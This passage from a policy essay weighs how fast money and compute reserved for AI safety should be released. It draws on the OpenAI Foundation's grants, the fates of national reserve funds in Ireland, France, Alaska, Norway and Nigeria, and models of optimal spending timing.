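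The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, raises the opposite worry. Nobody accuses it of failing to hold on to its reserve.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $27 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of AI, but set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

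The OpenAI Foundation appears to be on course for that. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But $1 billion is 0.6 percent of $167 billion, and at $1 billion a year the $25 billion would take 25 years.

Only part of the money will go to safety. The $1 billion also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes, and even the resilience programme includes making AI tools safer for young users and preparing for natural epidemics (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In October 2026 the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Such grants fit the foundation's broad purpose,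 but they mean that its total giving can't be counted as money released for safety.

Critics argue that the OpenAI Foundation should spend faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing, the foundation's shares will gain value faster than it gives money away. If the company builds AI that transforms the world, grants made afterwards will come too late to affect how that goes. And if the share price collapses, the foundation will lose money that it could have spent. One critic wants the whole $25 billion spent within two years. US private foundations must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. That rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, but 5 percent of its assets would be more than $8 billion.

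The foundation's defence is that it is new. OpenAI presented the $1 billion as a first step "as we quickly ramp up", and in March the foundation was still looking for an executive director. Others have argued more fully for patience. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. A new foundation that tried to give away eight times that in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. Grantees might also prefer to wait if the shares will buy many times more research in six years.

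The difficulty of hiring good staff can justify a slow first year, but not the lack of an end date for the $25 billion. The $1 billion has a date but is a flat sum, so it shrinks as a share of the reserve whenever OpenAI's value rises. One suggestion is a public target that grows, for example to 5 percent of assets a year by 2028, which would tie the amount to assets and set a deadline. The board would still face no penalty for missing the target, and all but one of its members also sit on the board of the company whose shares they would have to sell.

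## Have rules protected other reserves from being raided or hoarded?

Governments have written stricter rules than AI companies have for the money they were saving, and crises have since tested several of them.

| Reserve | Rule | Legal force | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's National Pensions Reserve Fund | No payments to the government before 2025 | Ordinary law | Banking collapse | €20.7 billion went into two banks between 2009 and 2011 |
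| France's pension reserve fund | Payouts from 2020 to 2040 | Ordinary law | Pension deficits after 2008 | Payouts of €2.1 billion a year began in 2011 |
| Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend | Yearly payment set by a formula | State law, subject to the annual budget | State budget crisis | The governor halved the 2016 payment |
| Norway's oil fund | Spend about 3 percent of the fund a year | Political agreement | Growing public spending | Spending stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 percent in 2024–26 |
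| Nigeria's Excess Crude Account | Save oil revenue above a budgeted price, with no formula for withdrawals | Weak | Demands from every level of government | The balance fell from about $20 billion to under $500,000 |

### Ireland and France

Ireland set up its fund in 2001 to help pay for pensions as the population aged. The *National Pensions Reserve Fund Act, 2000* required the government to pay 1 percent of gross national product, a measure of national income, into the fund every year until 2055. The government could not withdraw any money before 2025. Seven commissioners ran the fund, none of them civil servants or members of parliament. They could not indirectly lend the money back to the government by buying Irish government bonds.

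The fund therefore had most of what OpenAI's compute pledge lacked: a clear base, dates, an owner and audited accounts. A minister told the Oireachtas (2002), Ireland's parliament, that the ban on early withdrawals and the commissioners' independence insulated the fund from day-to-day pressures. These protections seem to have worked for several years. The government paid in €11.9 billion under the 1 percent rule between 2001 and 2009 (Oireachtas, 2015).

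Then Ireland's banks ran short of capital. In 2009 parliament gave the finance minister the power to direct the commissioners to invest in banks, and the minister had the commissioners put €3.5 billion into each of the two main ones, Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks (AIB). These purchases counted as investments, not payments to the government, so they did not breach the ban on withdrawals before 2025. An AI company could similarly get around a ban on lending out its safety chips by assigning them to a "joint" project with the product team.

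In December 2010, parliament overrode the ban. Section 76 of the *Credit Institutions (Stabilisation) Act 2010* allowed the minister to order payments to the government in 2011, 2012 and 2013, "notwithstanding any other provision" of the original law. The minister could also suspend contributions for two years and make the fund buy government bonds. The same section rewrote the list of the fund's purposes, putting pensions third.

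By then Ireland had asked the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for a rescue. The programme came to €85 billion, and Ireland had to provide €17.5 billion of it. The pension fund was to supply €10 billion of Ireland's share, according to the National Pensions Reserve Fund Commission's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2010* (2011). The commissioners sold assets to raise the cash, which left them only €5.2 billion to invest as they chose. In July 2011 the minister directed the €10 billion into the same two banks, according to the state auditor's report *National Pensions Reserve Fund*.

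By the end of 2013, the €20.7 billion that the fund had put into the banks was worth €15.4 billion, including cash already received, a loss of 26 percent, according to the fund's manager, the National Treasury Management Agency (NTMA's *National Pensions Reserve Fund*). A year later the government moved all the fund's assets, then worth €22.2 billion, into a new fund for supporting jobs and economic activity in Ireland. The government told parliament in 2015 that the need to provide for pensions had "not abated", but that the economy was the immediate priority.

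Ministers may have been right to use the money. A government that is struggling to borrow has little reason to keep billions in foreign shares while its banks collapse. The state also recovered the €29.4 billion it had put into three banks, and was about €300 million ahead by the time its stake in AIB had fallen to 3.3 percent, according to IFSC's *Minister Donohoe welcomes completion of €1.2 billion share buyback transaction with AIB*. But that is a gain of about 1 percent over more than a decade, and none of the money went back to the pension reserve, which no longer existed.

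The same financial crisis led France to draw early on its pension reserve fund, the FRR. The government had planned to build up €150 billion by 2020 and spend it on pensions over the next twenty years. But the crisis sharply increased the pension system's need for money, and the state changed the plan in 2010, according to France's pensions advisory council, the Conseil d'orientation des retraites (2025). The fund had expected to make 21 payouts between 2020 and 2040, according to FRR's *Strategic allocation*. Instead it had to pay €2.1 billion a year from 2011 to 2024, €29.4 billion in all, to the agency that repays France's social security debt.

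The state also gave that agency the yearly income that used to go to the fund. At the end of 2022 the fund held €21.3 billion, about a seventh of the original target, according to La retraite en clair, a French pensions information site.

Most of the French money still served pensions, because the debt came largely from pension deficits. Unlike Ireland, France did not divert its reserve, but it started the release nine years early and stopped adding to the fund. A foundation could make the same mistake by using money saved for the takeoff period to cover safety organisations' ordinary budget deficits in 2027. Every grant would go to safety work, but less money would be left when the work mattered most.

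Neither country's original schedule lasted until its first planned pension payout. An ordinary law had created each schedule, so a parliamentary majority could undo it by passing another.

### Alaska's automatic dividend

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into its Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. A formula in state law set the amount, so on paper the release schedule was fully mechanical.

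In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for the dividend, in line with the formula. In June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, leaving $695.65 million, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022. Legislators met in July but did not vote on overriding the veto. The Alaska Supreme Court later upheld it. In the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), Walker's attorney general said the ruling provided useful clarity while the state tried to resolve its "fiscal crisis".

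Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. Alaska's constitution prohibits dedicated funds, meaning state revenue that lawmakers earmark in advance for one purpose, but Wielechowski argued that the 1976 amendment creating the Permanent Fund had exempted the dividend. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the legislature's use of the fund's income goes through "normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes" (quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*).

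The formula had looked automatic for more than thirty years, but each payment needed the agreement of the politicians it was supposed to bind, and nobody had reason to notice this while they agreed. A company's release schedule could have the same hidden weakness if its directors keep the power to set each year's budget, so a lawyer should check for that power before anyone relies on the schedule.

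The $666 million that Walker vetoed stayed in the fund's earnings reserve, so the formula failed by releasing too little. The veto did not affect the fund's principal, which the constitution protects by restricting its use to income-producing investments.

### Norway's guideline

Norway's rule has less legal force than any of these, yet governments have largely kept to it. The state puts its oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global, or oil fund, and invests it abroad. Governments aim to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, the real return they expect over the long term (IMF 2025). If that forecast is right, they could do this indefinitely without shrinking the fund.

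The guideline dates to 2001, according to the encyclopedia entry *The budgetary rule*. Politicians first set it at 4 percent and lowered it to 3 percent in 2017, with the support of every party in parliament except one. The government spent 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and planned to spend 2.7 percent in 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). A government that spent 4 percent would break no law, but it would have to publish the figure in its budget, where parties that support the guideline would see it.

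Norway's governments have also had an easier task than Ireland's, because the fund has grown so quickly that spending a steady percentage of it pays for a lot of new spending. The fund rose from about 400 percent of mainland Norway's GDP, which excludes the oil industry, in 2023 to about 490 percent in 2024. In the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the share of the fund to be spent rises only from 2.6 percent in 2024 to 2.8 percent in 2026, but that money covers 26.8 percent of government spending, up from 21.5 percent. The IMF says the rule has served Norway well, but warns that spending is rising and tends to rise most in good times.

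The guideline would be harder to follow if the fund fell. If it lost 30 percent of its value, a withdrawal of 2.8 percent of the fund would become 4 percent, and the government would have to cut the withdrawal by a quarter to return to 3 percent. That cut would equal 6.7 percent of all central government spending. The government could spread the cut over several years, because the guideline applies over the medium term, but it would still be painful. Blöchliger, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, reports that the risk of a sudden drop has contributed to a debate in Norway about adding a separate rule for spending.

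While a company is growing, it can easily keep a promise to give its safety team a constant share of compute, because that team can get more chips without any other team losing some. A company that has kept such a promise only during a boom has not shown that it will keep it when chips are scarce.

### Nigeria's account

Nigeria set up the Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save the extra revenue when oil sold for more than the budget assumed. The account had a rule for deposits but no formula for withdrawals. In an example from the Nigerian advocacy group PLAC (2022), if the budget assumed $62 a barrel and oil sold for $100, the account was to receive the other $38. The balance reportedly reached $20 billion in January 2009.

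Withdrawals needed the approval of the federal, state and local governments, but all three shared in the money. In 2012 the federal government was aiming for a balance of $10 billion. It added $2 billion to the $6.9 billion in the account, then shared out $1 billion among the three levels of government while still short of its target. Yerima Ngama, the minister of state for finance, said "we are now comfortable", according to SweetCrude Reports. An AI company would gain just as little protection from requiring its heads of product, research and finance to agree before anyone takes the safety team's chips, because all three might want them.

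Nigeria's Excess Crude Account held $3.32 billion in 2014 and $480 million at the end of 2018, according to central bank figures in Nairametrics' *$1billion military spending shrinks Excess Crude Account to $480 million* (2019). By March 2023 the balance had fallen to $473,754.57, and it was unchanged in 2025, according to TheCable's *Accountant-general* (2025).

Some of the money served its purpose. The account was a major source of support for the economy in the 2008 financial crisis, when oil prices collapsed, according to *When rainy day funds run dry*, a study of corruption in the account. A presidential aide also said that a substantial amount had gone to Nigeria's newer sovereign wealth fund. But $1 billion went on military equipment, and the Nigerian newspaper Leadership describes the reasons for many withdrawals as opaque. In National Daily's *How governing politicians raided Nigeria's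 ECA when strapped for cash*, the politician Kingsley Moghalu blames the lack of a strong legal or constitutional framework.

Moghalu may be right, but a Nigerian government that ignored the account's purpose might have ignored a withdrawal formula too.

### Do rules restrain governments, or do restrained governments adopt rules?

The same doubt applies to Norway. Its political parties agree on saving oil money, so the country might have saved most of it without a guideline. To find out what a rule does, researchers have to separate its effect from the character of the governments that choose it.

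Simply comparing governments that have a deficit rule with those that don't can be misleading. Suppose five careful governments always run deficits of 1 percent of GDP, and five careless ones always run deficits of 4 percent. Four of the careful governments and one of the careless ones adopt a deficit rule, which changes nobody's behaviour. The governments with a rule then have an average deficit of 1.6 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for the rest. The rule seems to reduce deficits by 1.8 points even though it has no effect. Economists call this a selection problem, which is a form of *endogeneity*.

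Most of the statistical evidence concerns fiscal rules, not schedules for releasing a reserve. In *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?*, Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) combined 30 studies of such rules using meta-regression, a statistical analysis of why some studies find larger effects than others. Taken at face value, the 30 studies suggest that rules restrain budgets. But studies that do not explicitly deal with endogeneity give biased results, and there is evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Once Heinemann and his coauthors account for these biases, the effects are no longer statistically significant. Their evidence on the size of the effect comes from a small set of comparable studies, and they call it only suggestive.

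Caselli and Reynaud (2019), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?*, tried to get around the selection problem with data on 142 countries from 1985 to 2015. They reasoned that peer pressure and imitation make a government more likely to adopt a fiscal rule when its neighbours have done so. A neighbour's reform is weak evidence of whether the government itself is careful with money, so they used neighbours' reforms as an *instrument*, a source of variation in which governments have rules that does not come from the governments' own character.

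Caselli and Reynaud found that countries with fiscal rules had lower deficits, but the link disappeared when they used an instrumental variable to isolate the rules' effect. When they used an index of how well each rule was designed, instead of just whether a country had one, they found that well-designed rules did improve budget balances.

The method assumes that neighbours' reforms are connected with a country's deficit only through that country's own rule. This can reasonably be doubted, because neighbours trade with each other and often go into recession together. Failing to find an effect in noisy data also does not prove that there is none. Gaspar and Amaglobeli are more optimistic in *Fiscal Rules*. They accept that governments often break their rules, but conclude that rules have influenced behaviour on average and that well-designed ones have worked better.

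These studies give little support to the idea that merely having a rule protects a budget, and somewhat more to the idea that a good rule does. Comparisons of AI companies will have the same selection problem. If a company with a strict compute schedule spends more on safety than its rivals, the schedule may be the reason, or the company may have adopted it because it already wanted to spend more.

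### When boards hold on to the money

Universities provide the best evidence on hoarding. Many invest the gifts they receive in an endowment and have a policy for how much of it to spend each year. They typically spend a fixed percentage of the endowment's average value over the past few years, so that payouts do not swing with the stock market.

Suppose a university's policy is to spend 5 percent of its endowment's average value over the last three years. If the endowment is worth $1 billion for three years and then falls to $700 million, the average is $900 million and the payout under the policy is $45 million. That is 10 percent less than the year before, although the endowment has lost 30 percent. A nervous board might pay $40 million instead.

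In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (2014), Jeffrey Brown, Stephen Dimmock, Jun-Koo Kang and Scott Weisbenner found that boards do behave this way. Universities cut payouts below what their own policies prescribed after losses, but did not make matching increases above policy after gains. These extra cuts do not fit the theory that universities use endowments to keep spending smooth, or the theory that endowments are insurance for hard times, since a board would avoid such cuts in either case. Universities whose endowments lost money also cut staff.

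The behaviour was especially strong when an endowment was close to its value when the university's president took office. Brown and his coauthors interpret this as hoarding. A president may not want to be remembered for leaving a smaller endowment than they inherited, even if students and researchers would gain more from the spending. Fear that the market will fall further could explain a single cut, but a board that was only being cautious would have less reason to care what the endowment was worth when the president arrived.

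The head of an AI safety foundation could feel the same reluctance. If the foundation's shares lose value, the board may cut grants by more than its formula requires in order to rebuild the balance. Regulators have seen that banks, too, often avoid drawing on capital buffers meant for bad times.

Some reserves sit unused because nobody has a reason to think about them. In 2026 Ireland's government moved to close a €1.2 million contingency fund from 1923 that had not paid out in 22 years, even during the financial crisis (The Journal, *Ireland is officially closing its 103-year-old rainy-day fund*, 2026).

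### Why some rules held

Five national reserves are too few to measure what makes a rule last, and they differ in many ways. But legal force alone did not decide which rules lasted, since Norway's informal guideline survived and Ireland's and France's laws did not.

A law protects a reserve only if the people who want the money cannot easily change the law. Irish ministers could change theirs because they had a majority in parliament. Alaska's constitution barred the governor from spending the Permanent Fund's principal, but only an ordinary law protected the dividend. A schedule adopted by a company's board is weaker still, because the same board can repeal it at the next meeting without the public vote in parliament that Irish ministers needed.

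The size of the emergency mattered too. In late 2010 Ireland had to find €17.5 billion, and its pension fund held €22.7 billion, much of it in assets that the commissioners could sell quickly. The fund's chairman said this had made it easier to put such large sums into the banks. A reserve of AI chips would be at least as tempting, since a company can move chips from safety experiments to a product launch within hours. The emergency may also come from AI itself. The safety team will then need its chips most at the same time as the rest of the company does.

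Ireland has since tried to give future ministers other ways to respond to a crisis. Under the *Future Ireland Fund and Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund Act 2024*, the government must pay 0.8 percent of GDP a year into a new long-term fund until 2035 and can take nothing out before 2041. If the economy deteriorates, the lower house of parliament may vote to halve or cancel that year's contribution. A separate fund exists partly to support public spending in a downturn. This design is more realistic than the rule of 2000, because ministers can reduce contributions or use the separate fund before they break into the long-term one. But it is still an ordinary law, and no severe crisis has tested it.

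Whether a rule holds also depends on whether anyone will fight for it. An Irish worker who would turn 65 in 2025 was 49 in 2009, and probably more worried about keeping a job than about a fund that had never paid anyone a pension. Alaska's residents were used to receiving a dividend every year, and the governor's cut led to a case in the state's highest court, but they still lost half the payment. Beneficiaries can also oppose a rule, as in Sweden, where parliament softened the automatic balancing of pensions before the mechanism could cut them sharply. In Nigeria, the most organised interest group was the state governors, who wanted the money in the account shared out.

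The researchers and grantees who expect to use an AI safety reserve are the people most likely to defend it. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained, but it had little power after Sutskever left. A foundation saving for 2028 may not yet have grantees to defend its reserve, because some of the organisations it will fund do not exist.

Those who want to defend a rule must also be able to tell when someone breaks it. Disclosure did not prevent Ireland's withdrawals, which were public and had audited accounts for every transaction. But it does let Norwegians compare one published percentage with the guideline every year, while Nigerians often could not find out where the money went. For AI compute, Anthropic's 6 percent figure is a similar measure to Norway's, but there is no target to compare it with.

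## How fast should money saved for AI safety be spent?

Ireland and France abandoned their schedules, but they could at least predict, decades ahead, when their citizens would retire. A foundation saving for AI safety doesn't know whether the critical period will come in one year or fifteen, so it can't simply use the same formulas as pension funds and endowments.

Suppose the foundation is deciding whether to hold back $1 billion for two more years. If it owns shares in AI companies, the $1 billion might become several billion, and AI that can do research might let each dollar fund more work. Spending gradually also avoids waste, because a foundation that spends a lot at once runs out of good projects and funds weaker ones. But new organisations need money to start and then take years to hire and train people, so if the critical period comes before they are ready, the savings may buy nothing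 useful.

### A first worked schedule

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put these considerations into a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The model has a single funder who holds all the money M for reducing AI risk and earns a return r on it. Each year the funder spends x on research and y on influence over the companies that build AI:

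change in M = rM − x − y

Research spending adds to a stock of useful research, R, which slowly goes out of date. With Cook and Corlouer's own guesses for the numbers,

change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Because the exponent is 0.3, doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

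The two stocks together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little work barely changes the odds, more work raises them quickly, and beyond some point further work adds little. The best schedule is the one that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. These were the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's money per year:

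| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 to 6.5 |

If the problem is hard, the funder should spend fastest when AGI is near, because it has no time to save. When AGI is far off, it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3 percent a year, should spend at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35.

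Choosing the right spending rate mattered most when AGI was near. In the medium case with AGI around 2030, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39 percent in relative terms, compared with spending 4 percent a year forever. The relative increase was less than 2 percent in the hard case with AGI around 2050.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes choosing some of them. Cook later varied nearly all of them at random to find a spending schedule that did reasonably well across many possible worlds. The best fixed rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results rest on few random samples, but they are the closest thing to a tested formula for an AI safety fund.

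Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", an event that makes it clear to the funder that AGI is about to arrive. They guessed that it would give six months' notice and that the funder could spend only 10 percent of its money in that time, because shares take time to sell and the funder might doubt that the alarm was real. They also expected that doubling late spending on research would produce only 3.5 percent more research. Even so, having an alarm improved the result by 36 percent. It also raised the best spending rate before the alarm, which they had not expected.

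### What has changed since 2022

A follow-up paper, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), compared a forecast centred on 2027 with one centred on 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the later forecast, then learned the earlier one was right, could raise the chance of success by 35 to 40 percent by changing its schedule. Correcting the opposite mistake gained about 20 percent. But changing one's confidence in either forecast by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference. A foundation therefore need not rewrite its schedule whenever forecasters move a date by a few months, but it should respond to a large shift.

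In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. It put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. In 2022, when Cook and Corlouer chose their inputs, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI around 2040.

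The amount of money has changed too. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI safety, an estimate based on the effective altruism movement's total wealth. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after they published. Between $40 billion and $100 billion may now be available, mostly in shares of one company, Anthropic. Cook and Corlouer assumed that savings would grow by 20 percent a year at first, but Anthropic's share price nearly quadrupled between February and November 2026.

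Earlier AGI and a larger fund both favour faster spending, while higher returns favour waiting. The model does not separately account for research done by AI. Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects to use highly capable AI tools in the final period should assume higher returns to research after the alarm. The dispute that began in 2026 centres on this input.

### The case for waiting, and the replies

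The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that large donors should save most of their money for an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress in which AI does the work of improving AI. He made the case with Tom Davidson in Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Forethought, the research organisation where both work, does not appear to have published the draft paper behind the episode, but the grantmaking platform Manifund saw the draft and replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, the draft's main figure is that a large donor might give away 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks it should be more like 30 to 50 percent.

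Spending 5 percent of today's budget between August 2026, when Manifund replied, and the end of 2029 would average about 1.5 percent a year. Manifund's range is roughly 9 to 15 percent a year, which falls within Cook and Corlouer's range.

MacAskill expects AI investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times in value, because he thinks their prices don't yet reflect what is coming in AI. Manifund accepts that returns could be very high but points out that most future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth would grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion when total giving is $2 billion provides half of it. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion would be only about 1 percent of the total.

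Manifund's figures probably exaggerate the problem. They assume that money donors now hold will become available at $100 billion a year, whereas *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate of about $40 billion a year for all causes. Manifund also measures impact by a donor's share of all giving, which in effect assumes that each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. On that measure, waiting cuts the effect of the gift to a fiftieth. With the diminishing returns in Cook and Corlouer's model, waiting would cut it to about a tenth, which is still a heavy loss unless each dollar buys much more safety research later.

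MacAskill thinks AI that fully substitutes for human workers would let charities grow faster, because they would no longer be limited by how quickly they can hire and train people. The price of intellectual work would fall, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Running AI systems on safety problems is one of the few uses that might absorb almost any amount of money. But it is very uncertain whether a foundation could spend $10 billion or more well this way, and the foundation would be bidding for chips against companies that want them for capability research. A large foundation whose board meets four times a year might also act too slowly to get the bargains.

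Even a donor who takes AI labour seriously may still have reason to spend now. If far more money will arrive later from donors with the same aims, the current donor can spend now, while money is scarce, and leave the later donors to pay for AI labour.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much anyone will be able to change once the explosion starts. Manifund objects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. thezvi, in *AI #181*, goes further and calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". thezvi argues that by the time the savings are ready, either people will already be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and safety work will have plenty of funding. Buying AI shares may also speed up the development that worries the donor.

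This argument leaves out the period in between, when AI already does much of the research but nobody yet knows how things will turn out. Money could still matter a great deal if that period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's model, but if it lasts a few weeks, thezvi is right in practice.

Carol N (2026), who wrote Manifund's reply, attributes part of the disagreement to the two sides' different goals. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, the future could turn out far better or far worse, so steering towards the best outcome matters more than preventing extinction. A donor with that aim may see more clearly how to help once the explosion has begun. This argument for waiting is weaker for a reserve meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the reserve must be used before the catastrophe happens.

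The two sides agree more about what donors can usefully do today than their percentages suggest. MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities available now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thinks the best use of money is often to prepare for giving more later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they help new organisations find out what works and build trust, and they give donors practice. All of that takes time, however much money arrives later. MacAskill shares the worry that large-scale philanthropy may depend on step-by-step learning from experience that AI can't speed up.

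Manifund's own example of a large opportunity, the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 US elections, is less convincing. US charitable foundations can't legally pay for election campaigns, and many holders would consider spending a safety reserve on them a diversion of funds.

### What each side has to believe

A simplified calculation shows how far apart the two sides are. Suppose a foundation spends a share s of its money now and saves the rest, which grows tenfold before the critical period. Using Cook and Corlouer's exponent, the safety research it buys is

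s^0.3 + q × [10(1 − s)]^0.3

Here q measures how useful a given amount of spending is later compared with now. It takes account of AI labour, other donors' money and the chance that the spending comes too late. The best split satisfies

(1 − s)/s = (q × 10^0.3)^(1/0.7)

If money is equally useful in both periods, so that q is 1, the foundation should spend about 27 percent now, even though its savings will grow tenfold, because ten times the money buys only twice the research. MacAskill's 5 percent is best if q is about 4, meaning that money is about four times as useful during the intelligence explosion as it is today. Manifund's 30 to 50 percent is best if money is somewhat less useful then than it is today, with q between about 0.9 and 0.5.

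How much to spend now also depends heavily on the exponent. Cook and Corlouer thought it could plausibly be as high as 0.6. At that value, a foundation with q equal to 1 should spend only 3 percent now. AI labour might raise the exponent in the later period, because running a thousand more copies of an AI system is much easier than hiring a thousand more researchers.

### How much can grantees absorb?

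Holders of $100 billion would spend $5 billion a year at a rate of 5 percent, and $35 billion at 35 percent. The larger amount is 35 times what AI safety nonprofits now spend. In Cook and Corlouer's model, 35 times the spending produces less than three times as much new research.

Even modest growth in spending is difficult. By one estimate, the opportunities still open to donors are several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the value of the next dollar. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that the new AI wealth will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it.

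Funders are nevertheless growing quickly. The grants listed in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for AI safety work, total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion of the 2026 total with 70 AI safety staff, and the OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million with a staff of two. At Coefficient Giving's ratio, the field would need 350 grantmakers to give $5 billion, about three times as many as all the listed funders have combined.

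Larger grants need fewer staff per dollar. Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025, according to Smith. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes even larger grants for AI labour, paid in stages. A team would first get about $5 million, including $3 million for compute, to show that spending more on an automated method produces more safety. One test might be how many seriously harmful features the method finds inside AI models. If the results met a condition agreed in advance, the funder would pay $14 million, then $108 million if the method kept improving. The last two payments might be only a few months apart.

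This is itself a small release schedule, and it would let a funder build the capacity to spend large sums before the critical period. Its weak point is the measure of success, because a team under pressure to improve a number may raise it in ways that do nothing for safety, as the essay concedes. One commenter also asks whether success on such a measure would reduce the overall risk enough to justify $100 million.

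### Waiting well

A foundation that follows MacAskill's advice has to notice when the intelligence explosion begins and then spend faster than any charity has before. It would therefore be dangerous for a board to copy the date attached to the 5 percent figure into a schedule. If the AI Futures Project is right, the critical period could be over before the end of 2029, and a foundation still holding 95 percent of its money would have missed the chance to spend it when it mattered most. The release has to depend on an event rather than a date, and such an event is hard to recognise.

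Delay would greatly reduce what the savings achieve. In the example of a foundation with $10 billion and an 18-month takeoff, the foundation must spend $555 million a month to use all its money before the takeoff ends. If its board takes six months to agree that the takeoff has begun, that rises to $833 million a month for the remaining 12 months. In the simplified calculation with q equal to 4, a foundation that saves 95 percent but gets only a tenth of its savings out in time loses almost half of its total result.

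Case-by-case decisions work especially badly here, because the argument for waiting always applies. If AI shares are doubling every few months during the explosion, a board can always justify waiting on the grounds that next quarter's grants will be twice as large. A safety foundation could therefore hoard money because of its gains, whereas university boards hold money back after losses. Forethought suggests that donors who worry about their own values changing could irrevocably give the money to independent foundations with binding constitutions. That would guard against diversion, but the constitutions would also need spending deadlines to prevent hoarding.

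A fixed minimum for annual spending limits the damage. The table below uses the same calculation to compare spending three different shares of the money before the critical period. Each number is a percentage of the best possible result in that situation.

| Share spent beforehand | Money four times as useful later | Money half as useful later | Savings come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 100 | 86 | 41 |
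| 20 percent | 98 | 96 | 62 |
| 50 percent | 88 | 100 | 81 |

If MacAskill is right, a foundation that spends 20 percent of its money beforehand instead of 5 percent achieves only about 2 percent less. If the savings come too late, it achieves 50 percent more than it would have with 5 percent. The loss in the first case is small because the first dollars fund the best projects. It would be larger if returns diminished less steeply than Cook and Corlouer guessed.

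To give away 20 percent of a reserve over three years, a schedule has to require a minimum payout of about 7 percent of what remains each year. One foundation with $10 billion could probably manage that, since its first payment would be $700 million. Together, the holders of the $100 billion would have to find good uses for $7 billion in the first year. A minimum of 3 percent in the first year, 7 in the second and 11 in the third releases the same share and gives grantees time to grow. But it provides the least insurance in the first year, which is 2027 for a schedule adopted now.

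## What does a fixed share of compute for safety gain and lose?

Guaranteeing safety researchers a minimum share of compute every day is like requiring a foundation to pay out a minimum amount. Forecasters, an economist and the head of an AI company have recently worked on such rules for the takeoff period, but they disagree about how much a rule should leave to judgement.

### Floors, lags and risk limits

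In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow development of the most capable models. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers.

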